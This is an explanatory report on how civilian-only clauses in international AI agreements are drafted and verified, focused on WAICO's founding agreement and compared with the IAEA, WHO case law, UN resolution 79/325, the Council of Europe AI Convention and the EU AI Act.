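# Civilian-only mandates for international AI bodies: how they are drafted, whether they can be verified, and how they compare with the IAEA

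## What a civilian-only mandate is, and the three promises it can make

A civilian-only mandate is a rule in an international organisation's founding agreement that limits the organisation's work to non-military matters. The founding agreement, usually a treaty but sometimes a resolution, creates the organisation and gives it its powers. Such rules have long existed in nuclear energy but are new in artificial intelligence (AI). The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026, has one in Article 3 of its founding agreement (Magliveras, 2026).

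Drafters can use "civilian only" to mean any of three promises. The organisation may promise to keep its own work away from military subjects. It may give help on condition that nobody uses the help for military purposes. Or its member states may promise not to use their own AI for military purposes at all. A government can fully comply with one of these promises while doing something another forbids.

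The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes peaceful nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that governments keep their commitments to peaceful use, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a profile by the nuclear security non-profit NTI. It is the usual comparison for AI because it uses inspections to check a promise about a technology with both civilian and military uses. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) expect that any international agreement on AI will need similar checks.

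### The limits of an organisation's powers

Unlike states, which have a general competence to act on any subject, international organisations have only the powers that their members give them. A case from the 1990s, involving a civilian body that took up a military question, illustrates this rule.

In 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). A UN specialised agency such as the WHO may ask the Court only legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities, and the Court held that this one did not. The 22 functions listed in Article 2 of the WHO's constitution let it deal with the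 health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people from them, but the Court found that they did not cover the question of whether using the weapons is lawful. The answer would not change the WHO's work, because the weapons do the same harm to health whether or not their use is lawful. The WHO's assembly had reasoned that prevention is the only remedy for nuclear war and requires clarity about the law. The Court replied that the WHO may undertake only the prevention that falls within its listed functions.

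The International Court of Justice based this on the "principle of speciality". States give an organisation powers to promote certain common interests, and those interests limit the powers. An organisation also has implied powers, which are unwritten but which it needs to achieve its objectives, and judges interpreting its founding agreement may take account of its settled practice. Either could in time loosen a civilian limit. An express clause makes that harder, because the Court also quoted an older ruling that a body may use its functions to the full only so far as its statute does not restrict them. The Court added that, within the UN system, the UN itself is responsible for armaments and disarmament, but this ground applies only to specialised agencies. An AI body outside that system takes its limit from its own founding agreement.

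Lawyers call an act beyond an organisation's powers *ultra vires*. The Court held that a correct vote does not cure this defect, so the WHO's request failed even though its resolution had the required majority. But the Court also accepted that each organ initially decides its own jurisdiction, and it reviewed the WHO's decision because its own power to answer the request depended on whether the WHO had the power to make it. If the council of a civilian AI body approved a military project and no member objected, the project might well go ahead without any judge reviewing it.

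An organisation also cannot always disown an act by pointing to its mandate. Under Article 8 of the UN International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), the conduct of an organ or agent counts as the organisation's own even when it exceeds their authority, as long as they acted in an official capacity and within the organisation's overall functions. A civilian-only body might reply that a military project lay outside its overall functions. Even then, under Article 9, the conduct would count as the body's own if the body acknowledged and adopted it as such.

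### Dual use, and what an AI model consists of

A dual-use item or technology has both civilian and military uses. Software that finds flooded houses in satellite pictures can find parked tanks if it is trained on different examples.

AI is a loose term. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) uses it for a wide range of computing techniques that solve complex problems only human thought could once solve, such as making sense of a scene or processing language. Civilian AI also poses risks to international peace and security, which SIPRI's researchers discuss separately from the military uses of AI.

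An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, text or other outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example and distinguishes it from ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window and other software. A model's *weights* are the numbers that make it up. Training sets these numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the weights of its model R1 online for anyone to download, and a company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. *Compute* is the processing power used to train or run models, often counted in operations. The first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model on extra data to suit it to a task.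 For example, a hospital might adapt a general model using a large collection of medical scans.

Fine-tuning an existing AI model can cost far less than developing a new one. Building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues report, whereas some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples drawn from stronger ones. A government that receives a civilian model may therefore already have the expensive part of a military one.

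### Scope limit, assistance condition, peaceful-use undertaking

A *scope limit* is a clause that sets which subjects a body or treaty covers. It places no duty on anyone outside that scope. In a civilian-only organisation, it binds the organisation itself, which must keep its council, staff and budget away from military matters. A member state that starts work on an AI-guided missile does not breach it. The organisation would breach it by, for example, paying for research on targeting or issuing standards for armed drones. People are fairly likely to notice a breach, because members vote on the programme, staff carry it out, and anyone who can get hold of the budget can compare it with the founding agreement. In the WHO case, states objected. Borderline projects are harder to judge. The WHO could address the health effects of nuclear weapons but not their legality, and an AI body might face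 a similar question over a study of how military AI disrupts civilian networks.

When a treaty creates no organisation, limiting its scope to civilian activity exempts military conduct, so a state cannot breach the treaty through that conduct.

An *assistance condition* is a promise by whoever receives a body's help, usually a government, not to put that help to military use. It binds the recipient only in how it uses the help. The giver may take on a matching duty, as the IAEA does in its Statute, though only "so far as it is able". A recipient breaks the promise by diversion, which means moving something from a permitted use to a forbidden one, as when chips meant for a university end up in a weapons laboratory. The giver has the best chance of noticing, since it knows what it handed over and to whom, but that chance depends on the kind of help. A visitor can count chips, but an inventory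 can't reveal that model weights have been copied, because the original stays in place, and skills can't be inventoried.

A *peaceful-use undertaking* is a state's promise about its own conduct, whether or not it received help. It covers work that the state does with its own money, chips and people. States can draw it widely, to bar all military use of a technology, or narrowly, to bar one kind of weapon. A breach may not show up in any international body's records, because the evidence sits inside the state's own facilities. It might be discovered by foreign intelligence services or by inspectors, if the state has agreed to admit them, or revealed by insiders. The Biological Weapons Convention is a narrow undertaking with no formal process for inspection. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the convention, until defectors exposed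 the programme.

A founding agreement can contain more than one of these promises, so a reader has to check the subject of each sentence. "The organisation shall work only in the civilian field" is a scope limit. "Members shall use AI only for civilian purposes" would be an undertaking, which is a far larger commitment for a government to make.

### One training course, judged three ways

Suppose an international AI body runs a three-month course in fine-tuning for forty engineers from one member state. They practise on medical scans and go home to jobs in hospitals. Two years later six of them work for the army, where they use the same methods to train a model that spots vehicles in drone footage. Has anyone broken a promise?

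If the founding agreement contains only a scope limit, nobody has violated it. The body taught medical imaging, which is civilian work, and its former students are not its agents. The state made no promise about what its engineers would do afterward.

An assistance condition may well put the state in breach, since it accepted help and its army now benefits from it. The condition probably applies to knowledge the engineers gained if it covers all assistance, including training, but not if it covers only equipment and software. Even under the broader wording, somebody has to show that the six are using what the course taught them and not what they learned elsewhere, and the state may argue that its promise lapsed when the course ended. The engineers themselves are not in breach unless each of them signed a pledge.

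If the state has promised to keep AI out of military use, it breaks that promise when its engineers work on military AI, whether or not they went abroad for the course.

Small changes to the story would change the answers. The answers in the table apply if the assistance condition covers skills and the undertaking bars all military AI.

| What happens | Scope limit | Assistance condition | Peaceful-use undertaking |
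|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees from the medical course join the army and use their new skills there | No breach | Breach by the state | Breach by the state |
| The body itself teaches army officers to analyse drone footage, and they do so | Breach by the body | Breach by the state | Breach by the state |
| The army's engineers learn the same methods at a university at home | No breach | No breach | Breach by the state |
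| A foreign army hires the trainees | No breach | No breach by the home state, unless it promised to prevent onward transfer | No breach by the home state |
| The trainees stay in the hospitals, and the AI staff they replace go to work on military AI | No breach | No breach | Breach by the state |

The last row shows a problem for any body that gives help. All forty engineers do civilian work, and an auditor who visited the hospitals would find everything in order, yet the army has gained skilled people because of the course. An assistance condition covers how the help itself is used, but not any people or resources it frees for other uses.

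### From noticing a breach to verifying a promise

The convention had no machinery to find the breach that Soviet defectors revealed. Verification means deliberately gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping a promise. A panel of government experts described it in much the same way in a 2007 report, which appears in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008). The experts wanted verification to catch a breach early enough for the other parties to respond before the violator benefits, and they thought it would deter violators only if breaches had clear consequences. International bodies may do the checking, but the panel left the final judgement on compliance to the states.

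It also warned that attempts to break the rules with dual-use items "may not be detectable or confirmable as illicit". Detection and confirmation are separate problems, and the engineers' case mostly involves confirmation. Anyone with a staff list can find the six in the army, but confirming that their work draws on the course is much harder.

Researchers who study AI agreements use the word in the same sense. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contrasts compliance that other countries can verify with compliance that is merely "trust-backed". In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues define verification as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules", and they caution that many of the technologies it would need for AI do not exist yet or lack serious testing. They also distinguish a technical rule, such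 as a cap on the operations used to train a model, from its policy aim. Inspectors could confirm that every model stays under the cap without knowing whether the cap serves its purpose. "No military use" is a policy aim without a numerical limit, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' panel listed the precision of a promise's wording among the factors that determine whether a breach can be detected.

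## The World AI Cooperation Organization's civilian clause

Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal for WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Early reports, such as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, abbreviated the name to WACO and said the organisation would offer training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as an answer to calls from the Global South to close the digital divide.

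SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for a European project that follows standard-setting in China, traces the idea to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China issued in 2023. Two of those principles laid the groundwork: respect for national sovereignty in how states deploy AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN.

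### Signatures and ratifications

Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The Foreign Ministry's count had reached 38 by 9 November, according to Cao and Sun's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

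SESEC lists the first 37 by region: 16 in Asia (where it places Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan, India or any member of the European Union.

China calls all the signatories founding members, but Article 15 requires three ratifications before the treaty takes effect. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee of China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November. Three days later the Foreign Ministry said China was the first state to do so, which left two more ratifications needed. Until the treaty takes effect, the organisation that the civilian clause would bind does not legally exist.

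Three is a very low number for a body meant to be universal. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean who published a commentary on the agreement, thinks the drafters chose it so that work could start early. The risk is that WAICO opens with a handful of members and stays that small.

### Where the limit sits in the agreement

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all, to widen international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to address the technology's risks while promoting safe and trustworthy systems. The civilian limit appears in Article 3, which sets out the functions, and not in any of these purposes. In Magliveras's paraphrase, Article 3 expressly provides that WAICO "shall only engage in the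 civilian domain of AI".

That wording is Magliveras's paraphrase of the treaty, and small differences in the original would matter. "The organisation shall perform the following functions in the civilian domain" would restrict the listed functions but leave room to argue about unlisted powers. "The organisation shall engage only in the civilian domain" would cover everything it does. The paraphrase is closer to the second.

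The agreement's text is now public, so governments and outside lawyers can at least argue from it. Two days after the signing, Hárs (2026) complained in *WAICO emerges* that nobody outside the invited governments had seen the agreement, but SESEC later cited a copy on Digital Watch, a website that tracks digital policy.

WAICO's civilian limit appears among its functions rather than its purposes, but for most projects this probably does not matter. In the WHO case, the International Court of Justice went through the list of functions in the WHO's constitution. A court would therefore look at WAICO's functions too, and an express limit there would bar even a project that served the organization's purposes well.

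Because WAICO's purposes are not limited to civilian AI, members could still disagree about whether its implied powers extend to some military questions. Suppose a member asks WAICO to study accidents involving AI in air defence. Supporters would cite Article 2, under which the organisation is to address the risks of AI, with no exception for military ones. Opponents would cite Article 3. The opponents have the better case, but they would have to persuade WAICO's own Council. If the drafters had written "civilian" into Article 2 as well, the supporters would have had no broad purpose to cite.

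### What WAICO may do

Article 3 gives WAICO six functions. It is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members, strengthen cooperation on training and other capacity building, and align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also to support scientific cooperation and an open-source ecosystem, promote global AI governance in step with the UN, and work with other international organisations.

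*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a Xinhua report on the organisation's priorities (Sun and Zhou, 2026), lists capacity building first, which will consist of policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research. The matching platform is second, with a promise of practical projects suited to each country's conditions.

The civilian limit affects these functions very differently. In a training course, WAICO controls the syllabus and who attends, so its staff can keep both civilian. On the matching platform, WAICO introduces a supplier to a customer, who then make the deal themselves. The limit would stop WAICO from advertising a targeting system, but it would not obviously rule out advertising a satellite-image model for crop surveys, whatever the buyer later did with it.

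Open-source work is even harder to confine to civilian use. Anyone can download a published model, including the armed forces of countries that never joined WAICO, and there may be no identifiable recipient to ask for a promise. Technical standards are also hard to confine, because a common data format that lets two hospitals share scans can also let two military units share images. WAICO could therefore help military AI considerably even if it did only civilian work.

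### Who decides what counts as civilian

The agreement creates only two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council holds a plenary session each year, elects a chairperson with regard to fair geographical distribution, and may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. It may also admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organisations as observers. Magliveras notes that the agreement does not detail the chairperson's powers and expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so.

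Article 7 requires two-thirds of all member states to be present for a decision. The Council must first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20. Magliveras concludes that 13 votes could then carry a decision, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13, so 14 would be needed if everyone present voted. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be needed if everyone present voted.

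So if members disagreed about whether a project was civilian, fewer than half of them could decide over the objections of the rest. Their vote would not make a military project lawful, but the project might go ahead anyway.

If WAICO opens with the minimum of three members, two would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that a single vote in favour could then be enough to pass a decision, though only if the other member abstained and the rules counted an abstainer as not voting. If both voted, both would have to agree. In either case, two governments could set the first working definition of "civilian" for an organisation that 38 have signed up to, perhaps through early decisions about which projects to fund.

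### Money, membership and leaving

WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Union sorts countries into ten contribution classes, with an extra class for the least developed. Article 9 also permits contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this last phrase to mean that WAICO may sell services, possibly to non-members too.

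The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not prejudice, restrict, distort or alter WAICO's purposes, objectives or functions. Because Article 3 places the civilian limit on those functions, accepting an arms manufacturer's money for research on drone targeting would alter them, so the Council should refuse it. An unconditional gift from the same manufacturer could be accepted, as could money for a civilian project whose results the manufacturer hoped to use later.

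Membership is open to all states, subject to the Council's approval. Magliveras finds no criteria that applicants must meet, so a government can join without promising anything about its armed forces.

A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice. Its existing obligations, such as unpaid contributions, survive withdrawal. Its engineers keep what they have learned, and its ministries keep any models they received. A duty not to use that knowledge or those models for military purposes could outlast membership only if the agreement, or a contract for a particular project, had created that duty.

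### A scope limit, on the available evidence

Magliveras's commentary covers the articles on purposes, functions, organs, voting, finance, membership, entry into force and withdrawal. It describes no definition of "civilian", no duty on members to report how they use WAICO's help, no right of inspection and no conditions on that help. It also describes no procedure for settling disputes, so a member that thought WAICO was doing military work would have to object in the Council or leave.

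The commentary does not cover every article, so the treaty may contain verification provisions that it does not mention. But it points out several gaps in the agreement, such as the missing details on the chairperson and on the scale of contributions, and it would be odd for an international lawyer to pass over an inspection regime. Sun and Zhou's summary of the agreement also does not mention verification, though it lists the purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, among other matters.

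The same Xinhua report contains a more telling assurance that joining WAICO will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary" constraints on its own AI development. A promise to keep AI out of the armed forces would be a very large constraint, so it would be strange to advertise the treaty this way if it included such a promise.

The civilian clause is therefore best read as a limit on the organization's scope, which leaves members free to develop military AI. The evidence against a peaceful-use undertaking is strong. The evidence against an assistance condition is weaker, because such a condition could be in a short article that nobody has summarised, or appear later in the contracts for individual projects.

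### Why governments might want the limit

Neither the Foreign Ministry's account of the signing nor Sun and Zhou mention the civilian limit, so the reasons for it have to be inferred.

China's position on military AI may help explain WAICO's civilian-only limit. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2023 *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) calls on all states, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using AI for military purposes. It assumes that states will have military AI. If WAICO covered military AI, China would be inviting dozens of governments to discuss its armed forces in an organisation based in Shanghai. The limit lets China lead on AI without having to answer for its own military programme there.

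The civilian limit also makes WAICO easier to join. Hárs explains India's absence partly by the membership of Pakistan, which relied heavily on Chinese weapons in its last armed clash with India. If WAICO handled military technology, it would look much more like an alliance, and governments that want good relations with both China and the West would have more reason to stay away. The assurance about third parties seems to address the same worry.

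The clause is also diplomatically convenient because it resembles a limit the UN had already set. Under Article 3, WAICO is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, and a draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), for its new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, used the phrase "non-military domain".

The civilian label may also help with suppliers, since universities and companies that would not, or legally could not, join a military programme may be willing to work with a civilian organisation. This matters most to members under Western sanctions, such as Russia, Iran and Belarus, although a careful exporter would still check who was receiving the goods.

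Magliveras thinks that WAICO might in time issue legally binding principles and guidelines on AI without a new treaty. A drawback of the civilian clause is that any such rules would not cover military AI. Members that wanted rules for military AI would have to seek them elsewhere, for instance in the UN General Assembly, which has passed several resolutions on the subject.

### Critics and defenders

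WAICO's critics have mostly asked who will write the rules. Hárs calls its aims laudable but vague, notes that none of the statements about it discuss human rights, and expects that China could shape it to suit its own interests. Hárs also argues that states deeply in debt to China, such as Ethiopia and Kenya, had little choice about signing. SESEC asks whether an open structure will lead to real pluralism or to states adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. Magliveras sees newcomers trying to usurp a role that the UN should have filled.

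None of the three discusses what happens to WAICO's models and training after it hands them over, but some of their observations make that question more pressing. If most members have limited technical capabilities, as SESEC points out, outside help will make a bigger difference to them, to their armies as much as to their health services. They are also less likely to have specialists who could trace where the help went. And if Hárs is right that some members feel indebted to China, those members are unlikely to press China in the Council about a doubtful project.

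Defenders of WAICO talk about access and representation. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that AI governance is fragmented, lags far behind the technology, and seriously under-represents developing countries. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body six of whose member states were among the first signatories, welcomes a forum that takes into account countries still building their digital capacity.

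Guterres's position is less clear. Hárs writes that the Secretary-General avoided endorsing WAICO by name. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling the organization a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, which is friendly but doesn't say that states should join.

The defenders do not address military end use either. They could reply that checks would burden the poorest members and achieve little, since anyone can already download capable models. This is a good argument for models that WAICO helps to publish, but a much weaker one for a shipment of chips, a three-month course or a model fine-tuned for one ministry, because WAICO or the supplier knows who received the help and could ask for a written promise about its use. The Council approves outside funding and can create working groups, so it could probably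 introduce such a promise project by project without amending the treaty. The members would first have to agree to this, and China's state news agency had told them that joining would bring no unnecessary constraints.

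## How the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the European Union word the limit

Between March 2024 and August 2025, before WAICO's members did the same, the UN General Assembly, the Council of Europe and the European Union each kept military matters out of their agreements on AI, in different words and with different effects. The UN limited the work of two new bodies, much as Article 3 limits WAICO's. The Council of Europe and the EU were writing rules for governments and companies, so their clauses exempt military AI from those rules.

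### The UN's "non-military domain"

Resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), was the UN General Assembly's first on AI. The United States proposed it and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution excludes military AI through a definition, which says that safe, secure and trustworthy AI refers, for the purposes of the resolution, to "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". This limit had little practical effect at the time because the resolution is not binding.

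The limit matters more in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), because the resolution set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and others. According to the preamble, the activities of both are "limited to the non-military domain" and exclude AI for military purposes.

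The limit became tighter as governments negotiated. In the second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments had decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel itself had no express limit. In the third revision, dated 24 June 2025, negotiators wrote that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and does not touch on military development or use. That sentence described the resolution, so someone could still have argued that the Panel was free to consider military AI. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, ruled out that reading by naming the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue and replacing "focuses on" with "limited to". The Assembly kept that wording.

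The Panel may therefore summarise research on hiring software, medical diagnosis or data centres' electricity use. It is not allowed to assess how often targeting software misidentifies civilians as soldiers, whether AI in early-warning systems makes nuclear escalation more likely, or how far officers defer to a machine's recommendations.

The Panel can still cover some security research. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), SIPRI's review of the previous year, discusses the Panel among efforts to deal with the risks that civilian AI poses to peace. The Panel could probably cover research on whether a commercial chatbot helps terrorists plan an attack. It would have to leave out an army's use of the same chatbot to plan an attack, even though the chatbot's abilities are the same in both cases.

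The resolution contains no procedure for deciding whether a topic is military, so the Panel's members will have to make the initial decision, and they may well be cautious. They update the General Assembly up to twice a year, which gives any government a chance to complain. The Assembly may also reconsider the terms of both bodies at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

Military AI has its own resolution, 79/239, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, describes it as the Assembly's first on the subject. Earlier discussions had taken place in smaller groups outside the UN. The General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* has the reverse limit and "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". If a government runs one model for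 both hospital supplies and army logistics, diplomats on either side can decline to discuss it by pointing to the other, even though the civilian and military limits fit together on paper.

### The Council of Europe's three exclusions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations. Article 3 sets the Convention's scope and excludes defence, national security and research, each on different terms.

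Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The exclusion has no conditions, and "relating to" is broad enough to cover much more than weapons, including software that schedules aircraft repairs.

The Convention treats national security more loosely. Under Article 3(2), a government "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. The exemption rests on the assumption that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The explanatory report on the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) explains that any interference with human rights by such activities must have a basis in law, respect the essence of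 the rights, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

The explanatory report also states that the Convention covers a system with both security and other uses to the extent that the government intends it for the other uses. The Convention covers ordinary police work too, unless national security is at stake. The report has no matching passage on systems with both defence and civilian uses, so a government with such a system has more room to argue that the Convention doesn't apply. The report isn't binding, but it helps lawyers interpret the Convention.

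Under Article 3(3), the Convention does not cover research and development on a system until it is made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A military system could therefore stay outside the Convention for its whole life, because the research exclusion would cover its development and the defence exclusion would cover its use.

### Why the Council's defence wording dates from 1949

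The drafters copied the defence clause from Article 1(d) of the Council's founding Statute, which uses almost the same words to exclude national defence from the organisation's work (Council of Europe, 1949). They turned this limit on the organisation into an exemption for states 75 years later. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty has to be understood as a product of the organisation that negotiated it. Because its Statute excludes defence, the Council could hardly have written rules for military AI.

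Forde (2021), in *Council of Europe at 72*, gives three reasons for the 1949 clause, none of them to do with technology. Governments were deciding which post-war organisation would do what, they wanted to protect the authority of the new military alliances, and the few neutral states did not want to join anything that resembled a military alliance. In 1950 Winston Churchill used the Council's assembly to call for a European army. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, replied that national defence was outside the Council's scope.

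Governments also made the clause hard to remove. Most amendments to the Statute need two-thirds of the votes cast in the Committee, but a change to Article 1(d) needs all of them. In 1993 a British politician, Geoffrey Finsberg, led an attempt to revise the Statute that might have softened the clause slightly, but it failed.

In practice the Council has read the clause narrowly. Forde describes weapons spending and the choice of alliances as still largely taboo, but the Council regularly discusses how war affects human rights. Its Secretary General used a power of inquiry over the conflict in Chechnya in 1999. Forde thinks the narrow reading is right, because an organisation founded after a world war to protect human rights could not sensibly ignore war.

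The same words now appear in the AI Convention, so the same narrow reading might apply there. If an army used AI at checkpoints to decide which civilians to detain, the government would call this national defence. A human rights lawyer could answer that the Council has for decades treated the rights of people in war zones as within its remit, whatever its Statute says about defence. The lawyer would have the harder case, because holding a government to a duty that the treaty expressly left out is harder to justify than discussing the subject.

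Critics have concentrated on national security instead. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and warns that unclear limits make the law less predictable. That label leaves out the conditions attached to the exemption, but they mostly restate duties that governments already had under other treaties. Article 3 also makes the exemption easy to use without drawing attention. Governments must file a declaration on how they will deal with AI in private companies, but Article 3 does not require one when they rely on national security.

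### The EU's "exclusively"

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a law, not an organisation, so it has no programme of work to limit to civilian purposes. It places duties on those who sell or use AI systems in the EU, but Article 2(3) exempts them when they sell, deploy or use a system "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether the system belongs to a ministry or a private firm.

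Because of the word "exclusively", a company cannot escape the Act by finding one military customer. The Act does not apply to a firm that sells software for analysing aerial photographs only to armies, but under Recital 24 the firm must comply if it also offers that software to crop insurers. Even then, the recital leaves armies free to use the software for military purposes.

A military system can also come under the Act later. If the army lends its software to a flood rescue service, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and the rescue service must make sure the software complies unless it already does. This could be difficult for a small agency with no access to the developer's records.

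Conversely, when an army buys software that the firm made for crop insurers, the army's military use of it falls outside the Act, whether or not the army modifies the software. Using a civilian product for military purposes does not breach the Act, so the exclusion does not work like an assistance condition.

These details come mostly from a recital, one of the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act.

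Recital 24 also gives the reasons for the exclusion. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states and have separate rules for defence policy. The EU's legislators also considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, so they were relying on others to regulate it.

National security is harder to separate from civilian life than defence is. The AI Act covers police work to protect the public but not work to protect national security, and the same agency may do both. Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that this difficulty may limit the exception in practice. The EU's Court of Justice can also review a national security measure when it imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. It cannot review government practices that involve no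 private company.

The EU has begun to promote civilian and military AI together. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 lists defence as one of 11 priority sectors, which Bruun and colleagues call a departure from the EU's traditional separation of the two. The strategy includes plans for secure computing capacity and AI for military command, although the AI Act will not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

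| Text | Words that set the limit | Who decides what falls outside | Mixed use | Any check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution 79/325 | "Limited to the non-military domain" | The Panel and the Dialogue's chairs at first, then the General Assembly | No rule | Governments can object when the Panel reports |
| Council of Europe Convention, Article 3(4) | "Matters relating to national defence" | In practice, each government | No rule | None in Article 3 |
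| Council of Europe Convention, Article 3(2) | "National security interests" | In practice, each government | Other uses of the system stay covered | Existing human rights law still applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | "Exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes | The seller or user at first, then regulators and courts | The Act covers the product but not its military use | Regulators and courts can reject a claim that a system is exempt |

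The EU has the most precise clause and the only one backed by regulators. But the regulators' job is to make sure that civilian systems obey the law. They have no reason to look for military use of those systems, because it is legal.

### Does leaving out the military make agreement easier?

Supporters of dividing the field into civilian and military AI have some evidence. The General Assembly adopted both civilian resolutions without a vote. When it voted on two military resolutions on 1 December 2025, Bruun and colleagues report, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed both. The resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, including China's. The resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

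The opponents of the military resolutions include countries that a serious agreement would need. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* similarly describes the Council of Europe's exemptions as necessary to satisfy so many nations.

But a resolution that passes without a vote may have less support than it seems. The United States rejected the Global Dialogue in the UN Security Council in September 2025, a month after the Assembly had created it, and stayed away from its launch the next day. It objected that global governance would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. Leaving out military AI removed one obstacle to support but did not resolve these objections, which have little to do with military use.

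The UN also had more choice than the other two institutions about whether to exclude military AI. The Council of Europe would have had to work around its own Statute to include it, and treaties limit the EU's powers over defence. The UN General Assembly already debates disarmament every year. Its members could have let the Panel study military AI, and an early draft contained no express bar. The argument that an institution should keep to its own field is therefore weakest for the UN.

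Supporters also argue that military AI should be left to diplomats who understand weapons. A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. Its members agree that international humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. A panel of AI scientists would have to learn much of this from scratch. The strength of this argument depends on results, though, and there were three in 2026.

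### What the military forums produced in 2026

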